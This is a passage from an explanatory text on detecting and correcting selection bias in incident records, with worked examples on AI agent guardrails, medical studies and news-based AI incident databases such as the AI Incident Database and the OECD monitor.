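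A control that shows no effect is often harder to interpret than one that shows an effect. If the record held only 6 guarded outages and 2 unguarded ones, the ratio would still be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 15, so a reviewer might report no significant difference. Two biases can also cancel each other out. If guarded sessions were a third as long as the others, they would have about a third as many outages, and recording them at three times the rate would make the counts about equal.

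In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the main comparison's bias. Without that explanation, a control is weak evidence of whether a filtered record is distorting the comparison.

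### Loosen or tighten the filter

Severe events are harder to miss, so if a filter is causing the difference between two products, restricting the count to severe events should bring the relative risk closer to the truth. The table splits the original 600 guarded and 400 unguarded failures by the damage they did. In this version, the guardrail halves failures of every severity.

| Failures counted | Guarded, in record | Unguarded, in record | Recorded relative risk |
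|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 | 1.50 |
| At least a day's work lost | 248 | 290 | 0.86 |
| Customers' service went down | 48 | 90 | 0.53 |

The company hears about nearly every failure that takes down a customer's service, with or without a log, so the last row is close to the true relative risk of 0.5. A steady change in relative risk from row to row, as seen here, is a warning sign that the record is distorting the comparison. The test requires the same definition of severity for both products and enough severe events for a usable estimate.

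Núñez and Matthews rank medical outcomes by how easily knowledge of the treatment could affect their detection. Death from any cause is the least vulnerable, followed by death from a particular cause and then by emergencies such as a major stroke. Headaches, tiredness and other complaints that only the patient can report are the most vulnerable. The same disease can appear at several points in the ranking, since routine screening may miss diabetes that nobody would overlook in a medical crisis.

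However, the true effect may also vary with severity. A vaccine can prevent most severe illness while preventing fewer mild infections. A guardrail that interrupts agents mid-task might actually cause many small failures while preventing large ones, which would produce the same table even without the filter. A negative control at each level of severity can help separate the two explanations. If minor network outages also appear more common with the guardrail but major ones don't, the filter is the more likely cause.

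Severe outcomes may also be more confounded, as Núñez and Matthews warn. In Manitoba, the influenza vaccine appeared more effective against death from any cause than against respiratory admissions, even though influenza causes only some deaths. Switching to death, the outcome hardest to miss, seems to have increased the error. If the filter distorts every level of severity equally, switching outcomes won't change the relative risk.

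A reviewer can also vary who is in the sample. Griffith and colleagues describe research that used a COVID-19 symptom-tracking app to study ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. In an early version of the data, users who took these drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In a later, larger version, they were about twice as likely to report them, and among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs looked slightly protective, if anything. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between the samples. People on heart medicine may have followed their health more closely and so used the app more, while people with symptoms may have been more likely to remember to log in. The shifting results are good evidence of a problem, but they don't show which estimate was best, particularly since the last one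 also used test results instead of symptoms.

### Look for jumps when the filter changed

Sometimes a reviewer knows the date a filter changed, because a new reporting rule took effect or a newspaper published a story. If the products stayed the same, a sudden change in their recorded relative risk at that date probably came from the filter.

In the guardrail example, about 50 guarded and 33 unguarded failures are recorded each month. Suppose that in July the company extends the logging it uses for guarded sessions to unguarded ones. Recorded unguarded failures rise to 100 a month, guarded ones stay at 50, and the recorded relative risk drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Unguarded agents probably did not become three times as dangerous overnight. The 0.5 figure is probably the one to trust, because both groups now have the same logging.

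The test requires monthly report counts and the amount of use for each product, because a jump in reports changes the products' estimated relative risk only if it differs between them. The surge in complaints about the New Zealand antidepressant was stimulated reporting that affected one product, and it would have invalidated a comparison with a drug that had no television coverage.

Publicity can also affect which cases doctors detect. In *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026) discuss myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Once the public had heard of the link, doctors probably found mild cases soon after vaccination that they would have missed before vaccination. This would exaggerate the risk even in a study that compares patients with themselves at another time.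 Filters can also tighten suddenly, as when lockdowns and crowding kept people with other diseases away from hospitals.

A real change on the same date as a reporting change can produce a false alarm. Companies often introduce a new product version and a new reporting form together, and after a serious accident people may both report more and behave more carefully. The test can also miss a filter that changes slowly, as when European regulators put medicines on their monitoring list and reports rose gradually. It will miss a filter that never changes, however badly that filter distorts the comparison, because there is no jump to detect.

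### Plot events by the date they happened

A rise in reports can come from old events. If a company emails customers in June to ask about past failures, a chart by date of report will show a spike in June, while a chart by date of occurrence will spread the same failures over the previous months. If the company emailed only the customers of one product, that product's whole history will look worse.

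Delays in reporting can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose 100 failures happen every month, and customers report 40 of them that month, 30 the next month and 30 the month after. A company introduces a guardrail on 1 October and reviews its incident file on 31 December. By date of occurrence, the file holds 100 failures for each month up to October, 70 for November and 40 for December. The last quarter has 210 failures, compared with 300 in the quarter before, so the guardrail appears to have prevented 30% of them. Counting only failures that customers reported in the month they happened gives 40 every month and removes the apparent benefit. A reviewer should plot both counts, because either can mislead.

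This works only if the dates are right, and sometimes the event that gets a case recorded also determines its recorded date. Trang and colleagues describe a study in which family doctors asked about past asthma while giving an influenza vaccine, then entered the asthma under that day's date. Old attacks therefore seemed to coincide with the vaccination. Data on strokes and COVID-19 have a similar problem. A hospital may test a stroke patient for the virus on admission, so the infection gets the date of the stroke even if it began days earlier. Strokes then cluster on the recorded day of infection.

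A spike on day zero is therefore a reason to read the individual records. It isn't proof of an error, because some harms, such as severe allergic reactions, do happen within minutes. A database can also fill in missing occurrence dates with the report date, and the two charts will then agree even if the reports were late.

### Why a record can pass every test and still mislead

The original guardrail, which halves the risk, can appear to raise it by half even when every test comes back clean. Suppose that neither of its two recording probabilities varies with severity or changes during the year. The failures on both sides come from the same mix of countries and customers as the sessions do. The reviewer uses billing complaints as the negative control and finds no difference. The recorded relative risk is 1.5 at every level of severity, there are no jumps, and customers report failures on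 the day they happen.

A better control would have caught this error, but the reviewer can't confirm from the record alone that a control shares the filter, because that requires knowing how reports come in. Passing five tests also doesn't provide five independent pieces of evidence, since one stable difference in logging can escape four of them for the same reason. Griffith and colleagues say that it is generally impossible to prove that a method has overcome collider bias.

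A pass is still informative when the test could have detected a distortion. If network outages go through the same log and their relative risk is 1.0, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, a threefold selection factor for failures becomes hard to believe. The same estimate with an interval from 0.3 to 3 rules out very little.

A test that uses only recorded cases cannot detect failures that have no chance of entering the record, such as the one that wipes the log. Griffith and colleagues called for COVID-19 surveys of representative population samples, which would include infected people who had never sought a test. The equivalent for the guardrail would be to pick sessions at random and inspect the affected files directly, whether or not anyone had reported a problem.

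## Correcting the estimate or putting bounds on it

By inspecting a random sample of sessions, the company could also estimate the shares of failures its record had captured and use them to correct the comparison. Few analysts have figures that good. Some have only a plausible range for each recording probability, and others can only guess at what determines whether a failure gets recorded. Analysts who know less have to accept a wider range of answers.

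### Weighting cases by one over their recording probability

If a failure has a 20% chance of entering the record, each recorded failure represents five that happened. Inverse-probability weighting weights each recorded case by one divided by its recording probability. In the original guardrail example, each of the 600 guarded failures counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and each of the 400 unguarded ones as 1/0.2, or 5. The totals are 1,000 and 2,000, which gives the true relative risk of 0.5. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010) compares this to making extra copies of people who were unlikely to enter the sample and destroying copies of those who were almost certain to.

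Different kinds of cases may need different weights. Suppose large and small customers each had 1,000 of the unguarded failures, but small customers rarely reported theirs.

| Unguarded failures | True number | Recording probability | In the record | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 1,000 | 35% | 350 | 2.86 | 1,000 |
| Small customers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

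The total is right, but half of it depends on 50 cases. By chance, there could easily have been 40 or 60, and the weighted total for small customers would then be 800 or 1,200. An error in the probability matters just as much. An analyst who estimated the probability at 4% would use a weight of 25 and get 1,250.

Now suppose that small customers have no way to report a failure unless the guardrail logs it, and that large customers report 40% of theirs. The record again holds 400 unguarded failures, but all come from large customers. Weighted by 2.5, they count as 1,000. The guarded total is also 1,000, so the guardrail looks useless even though the analyst used the correct probability for every recorded case. Weighting can't account for small customers' unguarded failures, because none were recorded. The analyst could still limit the claim to large customers, or look for another source of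 data on small ones.

### Correcting a London hospital's figures on COVID-19 deaths

Researchers who have only a hospital's records can sometimes take the recording probabilities from another source. Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, using adult COVID-19 patients at Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in South London. Among first-wave patients, the hazard ratio for death in Black patients compared with White patients was 0.63, after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and medical history. (A hazard ratio compares the rates at which people die over time, and can be read much like a relative risk.) Studies of the wider population, however, had found that Black people were more likely to die of COVID-19.

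The trust had no data on people who stayed at home, so Learoyd and colleagues estimated the chance of admission from a published analysis of OpenSAFELY, a platform that holds the records of English general practices. The analysis gave the number of adults in each ethnic group who went into hospital with COVID-19 and the number who died, but not how many of the dead had been in hospital, so they assumed 90% for every group. Among people who survived, the chance of admission was estimated at 0.126% for White adults and 0.238% for Black adults. Each White survivor in the hospital data therefore counted as about 790 people, each Black survivor as about 420, and each person who died as 1.1.

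| Compared with White patients | Hazard ratio before weighting (95% interval) | Hazard ratio after weighting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, first wave | 0.63 (0.39 to 1.00) | 1.06 (0.56 to 2.00) |
| Asian, first wave | 1.73 (0.99 to 3.01) | 2.43 (1.05 to 5.62) |
| Black, both waves | 0.91 (0.65 to 1.27) | 1.29 (0.87 to 1.93) |
| Asian, both waves | 1.94 (1.28 to 2.93) | 2.06 (1.15 to 3.67) |

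The 90% figure was too high. Official statistics suggested that only 72% to 82% of Londoners who died of COVID-19 died in hospital. Changing the figure for everyone made little difference because the chance of admission for people who died is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the selection factor and leaves 0.126/0.238, or about 0.53. The results changed much more when the researchers lowered the chance of admission only for people from ethnic minorities who died, and the hazard ratios for those groups rose and became less certain. The result is therefore most sensitive to the input with the weakest evidence, since there were no data on this difference, only news reports that some groups were reluctant to go to hospital.

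The weights also leave out age and sex, because the published tables didn't break the figures down far enough. The weights are so large that the intervals are wide, and the interval around the corrected estimate of 1.06 still includes the original estimate of 0.63.

Learoyd and colleagues judge the correction a success because it brought their estimates closer to those of other studies. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one of those studies is the OpenSAFELY analysis that supplied the weights. The weights also change which risk the figures estimate. The admission chances are for all adults, infected or not, so the weighted figures estimate an adult's risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it, while the unweighted figures estimate the risk of death for patients already in hospital. Black Londoners could have had a higher risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it, but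 a lower risk of dying once in hospital.

### Bounds when only ranges are available

A company often knows only roughly what share of failures it hears about. Suppose it records 100 failures from guarded sessions and 200 from the same number of unguarded sessions, so the recorded relative risk is 0.5. The company is confident only that customers report between 10% and 50% of failures in each group. The true number of failures is then between 200 and 1,000 for guarded sessions and between 400 and 2,000 for unguarded ones. The true relative risk could be as low as 200/2,000, or 0.1, which would mean the guardrail prevents 90% of failures, and as high as 1,000/400, or 2.5, which would mean it multiplies them by two and a half.

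| True relative risk if customers report... | 10% of unguarded failures | 25% of unguarded failures | 50% of unguarded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of guarded failures | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 25% of guarded failures | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% of guarded failures | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An analyst can narrow these worst-case bounds in two ways. The first is to consider the two reporting probabilities together. The relative risk can be as low as 0.1 or as high as 2.5 only if the two groups' probabilities are at opposite ends of the range, which is hard to believe if similar customers fill in the same form. The analyst may know more about the ratio of the two probabilities than about either probability alone. If neither kind of failure is more than 1.5 times as likely to be reported as the other, the true relative risk is between 0.33 and 0.75, however low reporting is overall.

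The other way is to use outside facts. If insurance claims prove there were at least 800 unguarded failures, then customers reported at most 25% of them, and the upper limit falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

A record that includes successes allows bounds on the failure rate without any guess about reporting. Suppose staff check 80% of sessions and find that 2% of those failed. The failure rate for all sessions is at least 1.6%, if no unchecked session failed, and at most 21.6%, if all of them did. Zetterstrom and Waernbaum (2023), in *SelectionBias*, call such limits assumption-free bounds and warn that they can be too wide to be useful when the outcome is rare. For example, if staff checked 80% of sessions with the guardrail and 80% without it, and found failure rates of 1% and 2%, the relative risk could be anywhere from 0.04 to 13.

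Outside facts can help a great deal here too. In *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*, Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2022) used UK Biobank to estimate how staying at school until 16 affected people's chance of earning more than £31,000 a year. Without correction, the estimate was an increase of 18 percentage points. They then allowed traits such as education, income and age to affect the odds of joining the database, each by a factor of up to two for a typical difference between people (one standard deviation). Under that assumption, the effect could be anywhere from minus 134 to plus 94 points, which rules out almost nothing.

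But the weights that produced those extremes implied that about 96% of British households had incomes above £31,000, when only 21% did. Tudball and colleagues kept only weights that matched the 21% figure, the database's 5.5% response rate, the proportion of men and the average age. The range shrank to between 8 and 22 points, or 4 to 38 after allowing for chance. The narrower range still assumes that their list includes every trait that matters and that no trait has more influence than they allowed.

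### The tipping point

An analyst can also calculate how much reporting rates would have to differ between guarded and unguarded failures to account for the whole finding. The true relative risk is 1 when the selection factor equals the recorded relative risk. A recorded relative risk of 0.5 therefore reaches this tipping point if guarded failures are half as likely to be reported as unguarded ones, for example 25% against 50%. A smaller difference would make the finding doubtful. With 100 and 200 recorded failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.64, so reporting rates of 32% against 50% would bring its upper end to 1.

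A twofold difference in reporting is not unusual. Hospital staff had reported about 14% of harmful events in one of the two American chart reviews described earlier and about 1% in the other, though the reviews defined harm differently. But a guardrail that writes a log should make its failures easier to report, in which case the true benefit is larger than the record suggests. Dismissing the finding therefore requires a reason to think this guardrail would cut reporting in half. It might do so, for example, by hiding the error messages that prompt customers to complain.

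The tipping point is easy to calculate, but it is only one point. Chung and Lin plot the corrected estimate under a range of scenarios, so readers can see how it changes on either side of the tipping point.

### When an unmeasured cause affects who gets recorded

In the earlier example, staff reviewed unguarded sessions more often on hard tasks, and correcting the estimate required a record of each task's difficulty. Without that record, difficulty is an unmeasured cause of both failure and review. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) derives a limit on how much such a cause can distort the estimate.

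Their method starts by arranging the comparison so that the recorded relative risk is above 1. A guardrail with a recorded relative risk of 0.5 becomes a relative risk of 2 for working without it. Call the group with the higher recorded risk group 1 and the other group 0. The analyst has to supply four numbers:

- h1 and h0 are the most by which the unmeasured cause can multiply the risk of the outcome in group 1 and in group 0.
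- m1 is the most by which any level of that cause is more common among recorded members of group 1 than among unrecorded ones.
- m0 is the most by which any level of it is more common among unrecorded members of group 0 than among recorded ones.

The recorded relative risk can then exceed the true one by a factor of no more than

[h1 × m1 / (h1 + m1 − 1)] × [h0 × m0 / (h0 + m0 − 1)].

A group's bracket equals 1 if the cause has no effect on the outcome in that group, or if the cause has the same distribution among the group's recorded and unrecorded members.

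Smith and VanderWeele apply this to a Brazilian study of Zika virus and microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, but it included only live births and stillbirths, not miscarriages or abortions. Access to medical care might affect both abortion and the risk of microcephaly. If access changes that risk by up to a factor of two in both groups, and m1 is 1.7 and m0 is 1.5, then the brackets are 1.26 and 1.2, their product is 1.51, and the true odds ratio is at least 73.1/1.51, or 48.4.

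They also give a shortcut for readers who don't want to choose four numbers. If all four are equal, each must be at least √R + √(R − √R) to explain away a recorded relative risk of R. This minimum is 2.9 for a relative risk of 3, and 16.6 for the Zika study, or 6.7 for the lower end of that study's confidence interval. Few social or behavioural factors have effects that strong, so selection is a very unlikely explanation for the Zika finding.

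The bound can be wider than necessary. For example, staff found failures in 18.4% of the unguarded sessions they reviewed and 11% of the guarded ones, so the recorded relative risk without the guardrail was 1.67, although the guardrail had no effect. Hard tasks fail ten times as often as easy ones, so h1 and h0 are both 10. Hard tasks made up 91% of the unguarded sessions that staff reviewed and 34% of those they didn't, so m1 is 2.6. Difficulty didn't affect which guarded sessions staff reviewed, so m0 is 1. With these values, the distortion is at most a factor of 2.27, and the true relative risk is at least 1.67/2.27, or 0.74. The analyst would correctly conclude that the guardrail may have no benefit, but couldn't rule out that it does considerable harm.

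*Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) derives tighter bounds from the same four numbers. A bound is sharp if no narrower one is possible without further data or assumptions. The tighter bounds use the share of each group that got into the record. Staff reviewed 27.5% of the unguarded sessions, and the 18.4% failure rate in those needs no correction. The other 72.5% could have failed less often, by a factor of up to 2.27. The failure rate for all unguarded sessions is therefore at least 18.4% × (0.275 + 0.725/2.27), or 10.9%. Dividing by the guarded rate of 11% gives a relative risk of at least 0.99, very close to the true value of 1.

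This helps more when the record covers more of the population. In Zetterstrom and colleagues' simulations of relative risks, it cut the average distance between the bound and the true value (on a log scale) by about half when the record held half of the population, and by three quarters or more when the record held 80%. Without the recorded shares, the two bounds were almost identical. The gain would also be small for a record that holds 1% of cases.

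Both methods assume that, among people with the same treatment, the unmeasured cause explains the whole connection between the outcome and getting into the record. Mitchell and colleagues explain that in a study restricted to patients, the unmeasured cause has to represent every common cause of getting the disease and of how the disease then develops. Zetterstrom and colleagues call the assumption strong for many real applications. They also found that Smith and VanderWeele, in one of their own examples, had wrongly taken a related assumption to hold. A list of reported failures doesn't meet this assumption, because the failure itself puts a session on the list. The bound is for reviewed samples and groups of patients, while a list of failures needs the simpler bounds based on reporting.

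### Probabilistic bias analysis

Worst-case bounds don't show which values inside them are likely. In probabilistic bias analysis, the analyst tries to estimate this by choosing a range for each unknown recording probability and judging how likely each value in that range is. A computer draws one value for each probability, corrects the estimate, adds random variation to represent sampling error, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst reports the middle and the spread of the results.

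In the example with 100 guarded and 200 unguarded failures on record, suppose that every reporting probability from 10% to 50% is equally likely and that the two groups' probabilities vary independently. Ignoring sampling error, 95% of the corrected relative risks then lie between 0.15 and 1.7, which is narrower than the worst-case range of 0.1 to 2.5. But the result depends heavily on the ranges assumed for the reporting probabilities. Each row of this table uses the same record and keeps every probability within the original 10% to 50%.

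| Reporting of guarded failures | Reporting of unguarded failures | Median relative risk | Results above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% | 0.50 | 14% |
| 30% to 50% | 10% to 30% | 0.25 | None |
| 10% to 30% | 30% to 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

The 14% is therefore the probability that the guardrail does harm only if the company has good reason to believe the ranges in the first row. Drawing the probabilities independently also makes the results too spread out if reporting in the two groups rises and falls together.

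Gustafson and McCandless's own example has the same weakness. They reanalysed a study that found an odds ratio of 2.75 between drinking coffee and pancreatic cancer. Its controls were other hospital patients, some of whom may have given up coffee because they were ill. With the fixed recording probabilities they considered perhaps the most realistic of those they tried, the corrected odds ratio was 2.73, so selection seemed not to matter. But those probabilities imply that under 2% of people with pancreatic cancer took part. When they used distributions in which nearly all people with the cancer took part, the odds ratio fell to 2.12, with an interval from 1.28 to 3.66. If almost every cancer patient takes part, coffee can hardly affect their chance of inclusion, but it can still affect the controls' chance, so the two effects no longer cancel.

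The second set seems more believable, but even that answer was probably wrong, because later studies largely refuted the link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. The interval of 1.28 to 3.66 allowed for chance and one kind of selection, but not for confounding, mistakes in what people remembered drinking, or the possibility that the researchers had tested many foods and drinks and found one association by luck.

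### Why the ordinary E-value doesn't measure selective reporting

Many medical papers report an E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to account for the whole finding. It is the smallest relative risk that would have to link the confounder to both the treatment and the outcome. For a finding with a relative risk R above 1, the E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For the guardrail with a recorded relative risk of 0.5, R is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. A twofold difference in reporting is enough to explain the finding, so treating the E-value as a measure of selective reporting would overstate the difference needed. Selective reporting multiplies the relative risk directly, while a confounder has to be stronger because it acts only through its links with both treatment and outcome.

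*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much more often an AI system's failures lead to harm when people have less control over it. In a passage on selection bias, the paper notes that the AI Incident Database mostly captures events that attract attention. It sensibly suggests worst-case bounds for the unreported incidents, then offers the E-value as a "complementary summary". The paper correctly defines the E-value in terms of an unmeasured confounder and doesn't calculate one for any data. But offering it in this passage comes close to inviting readers to use it for selection bias, which it doesn't address. Srivastava and Sah want future studies to be able to detect a threefold increase in harm with automation. The E-value for a threefold increase is 5.4, yet reporting alone could produce that increase if harm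 from highly automated systems were three times as likely to make the news.

Some of the confusion may come from the formulas. In two special cases, Smith and VanderWeele's shortcut for selection bias uses the same formula as the E-value, but the result describes different relationships, such as the one between an unmeasured cause and getting into the study. The Belgian study *Severity of infection with the SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.7 lineage among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* used a separate measure, the multi-bias E-value, to consider confounding and selection together. For a list of reported incidents, the tipping point is simpler and more relevant because it is the difference in reporting itself.

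## Judging trends and product comparisons in news-based AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public records of AI incidents. Both rely mainly on news stories. People often cite their counts as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that one product is riskier than another.

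### How news stories become incidents

People submit articles to the AI Incident Database about AI systems that harmed or nearly harmed someone, and editors decide whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors submitted stories they happened to read, though some used keyword alerts or AI tools to find and translate stories.

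The OECD's automated monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. It merges articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns months later, for example because a family sues, can become a second incident. At the start of 2026, the monitor's count reached 435 incidents in a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

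One example of the effect of merging is a search by Mengesha and colleagues for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 entry from 2024 and 3 from 2025 were left.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests in which researchers provoked the bad answers themselves, and three were broad stories covering many cases. One of the broad stories was OpenAI's announcement of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The total number of harms described in the entries rose from 2 in 2024 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from that announcement and one other entry, so OpenAI's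 publication of a statistic helped make 2025 look at least 5,000 times worse than 2024.

The two databases probably draw on much of the same press coverage, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete, as with capture-recapture.

### From 233 incidents to 362

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But the trade magazine Voice&Data reports 346 for 2025, based on an analysis of the same database by the news site Cybernews.

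The most likely explanation is that Cybernews counted earlier, because editors keep adding incidents from past months. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), editors added incidents 1254 to 1361 from November 2025 through January 2026. Incident 1356 is dated 9 July 2025, so they added it almost four months after the event at the earliest. Sixteen late additions would raise the count from 346 to 362. Cybernews may also have left out some entries on purpose.

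Some kinds of incident are reported much later than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an average delay of 170 days between an incident with a self-driving car and the reports about it. For deepfakes, which are fake but realistic videos, images or voices, the median delay since 2021 was one day. The latest year in the database is therefore always incomplete, and more so for some harms. A fair comparison would use the 2024 count from early 2025 and the 2025 count from early 2026. If the figure of 233 for 2024 comes from a later count, that year had more time to accumulate reports, and the 55% increase is too low.

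A claim about risk also has to account for how much people use the systems. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025, according to sources that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of weekly users was about 2.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. A 55% rise in incidents would then mean that the risk per user had fallen by about 40%, provided that all of the incidents were chatbot failures and that journalists and volunteers were equally likely to record them in both years.

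However, a large share of the incidents have little to do with how many people use chatbots. Of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews count, 179 involved deepfakes. MIT's incident tracker, which classifies every entry in the database, likewise attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. Each attempt to deceive someone with a deepfake scam is an opportunity for harm, and nobody has a count of those attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether deepfake investment scams in the United States were becoming more or less successful, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell.

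The database records little of this harm. It had 21 matching entries for 2025, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI that year. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or a consumer organisation.

The total also combines trends that went in opposite directions. TIME reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those arising from people's interactions with chatbots rose. To support a claim about risk, the comparison would need to cover one kind of harm, include a count of the opportunities for that harm, and give some reason to think that the probability of an incident being recorded stayed the same.

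### Do stable biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that imperfect data can still be used to judge trends. They accept that any single count may be badly wrong, but argue that stable biases cancel when one year is compared with another, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. As in a comparison of two products, only the ratio of the recording probabilities matters, so a database that captures 1% of incidents in both years still gives the correct 55%.

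A small change in the probability that an incident is recorded is enough to produce a 55% rise. An increase from 1% to 1.55% would do it, even if no more incidents occurred. A few energetic volunteers could have that effect on a database with 123 named contributors, and so could newspapers that hired more reporters to cover AI. The probability could also fall if journalists stopped writing about failures that had become routine.

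Even if each type of incident keeps the same probability of being recorded, those probabilities don't cancel out of a comparison between years when the mix of incidents changes. In this invented example, 5% of deepfake scams and 1% of other incidents reach the database in both years.

| | Deepfake scams | Other incidents | All incidents | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 140 |
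| Second year | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 220 |

The database shows a 57% rise, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. The mix of incidents really has changed since 2022, when cases involving video, voice and image generators began growing rapidly in the database. Counting each kind of incident separately removes this error but leaves fewer cases in each count.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats the OECD's own monitor more cautiously. It sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which avoids treating the total as a measure of risk. But themes have the same problem as severity levels, because the share of privacy stories, for example, could fall while their number rose.

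### ChatGPT's 35 incidents

In the Cybernews count, ChatGPT appears in 35 incidents from 2025, while xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini appear in 11 each. Most entries name no product, so this comparison uses at most 68 of the 346.

A product can appear in an incident it did not cause. The 35 include copyright disputes in German courts as well as cases in which ChatGPT may have worsened someone's mental health. Incident 1356, the late addition from July, names all four products, but only because a browser extension had reportedly copied people's private conversations with them. It is unclear whether Cybernews counted it. If so, the incident accounts for one of the 11 mentions for each of the three smaller products.

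Adjusting for use reverses the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT received 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main AI sites in 2024 and 2025. The other three together have 33 mentions and at most the remaining 25% to 40% of the traffic. ChatGPT's rate of mentions per unit of traffic is therefore at most 0.71 times the combined rate of the other three if its share was 60%, and at most 0.35 times if its share was 75%.

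This doesn't show that ChatGPT is the safer product. Web traffic leaves out phone apps, software that other companies have built on these models, and the AI answers in Google's search results. Nobody knows how likely each product's failures are to be recorded, either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A failure of the best-known chatbot is probably more likely to become a story, and to be named in it. If the four products had equal use and equal risk, but ChatGPT's failures were about 3.2 times as likely to enter the database under its own name, ChatGPT would appear 35 times for every 11 appearances by each of the others.

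The ranking also depends on whether one counts products or companies. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet ranks higher even though Gemini has less than a third of ChatGPT's mentions in the Cybernews count. Both results can be right because Alphabet has many other AI systems, including self-driving cars, and the paper's 1,901 incidents presumably cover more than one year.

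A sound comparison of chatbots would start with one task, such as answering American teenagers who mention self-harm. It would need data that counts of news stories can't provide: the number of such conversations each chatbot had, and the number of bad answers found when the same people check random samples from each chatbot equally carefully.

### Checking the database against mandatory reports

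Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the AI Incident Database can be compared with a much fuller record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database month by month. California received up to 22 collision reports in a month, while the database had at most 4 incidents. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for late news coverage.

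They then tested whether the database could at least show what stage a risk had reached. They defined six phases, adapted from how health agencies describe epidemics: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They used fixed rules to assign each month a phase, once from the database and once from California's reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (The stated comparison period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74 months.) Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

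That is a poor result, but it may overstate the database's failure in two ways. First, the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules assigned those months "no evidenced occurrence". That phase never appears in California's series, so those months could not have matched. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times. Second, the database series seems to have included crashes that California's reports would not cover, such as those of Teslas under human supervision, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different populations of cars.

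Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people can learn more from the same entries. They left out Teslas and incidents outside California, read the remaining reports, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the first incident involving its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise withdrew. A statistical search had found sudden changes in California's series in December 2021 and August 2023, and the researchers believe their second and third dates recovered the most important of these.

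This is encouraging but not a strong test. The readers were the researchers themselves, who were also analysing the California data, and they describe no independent panel that hadn't seen it. One of their dates is two months from the nearest break and the other is six. They also acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. To measure danger, they needed California's mileage figures. Between December 2020 and November 2024, incidents per million miles seemed to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

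Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's reports, so nobody can check the experts there. The researchers' rules classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated" for deepfake incidents. The researchers changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk. They may well be right, but the final label rests on their judgement rather than their rules.

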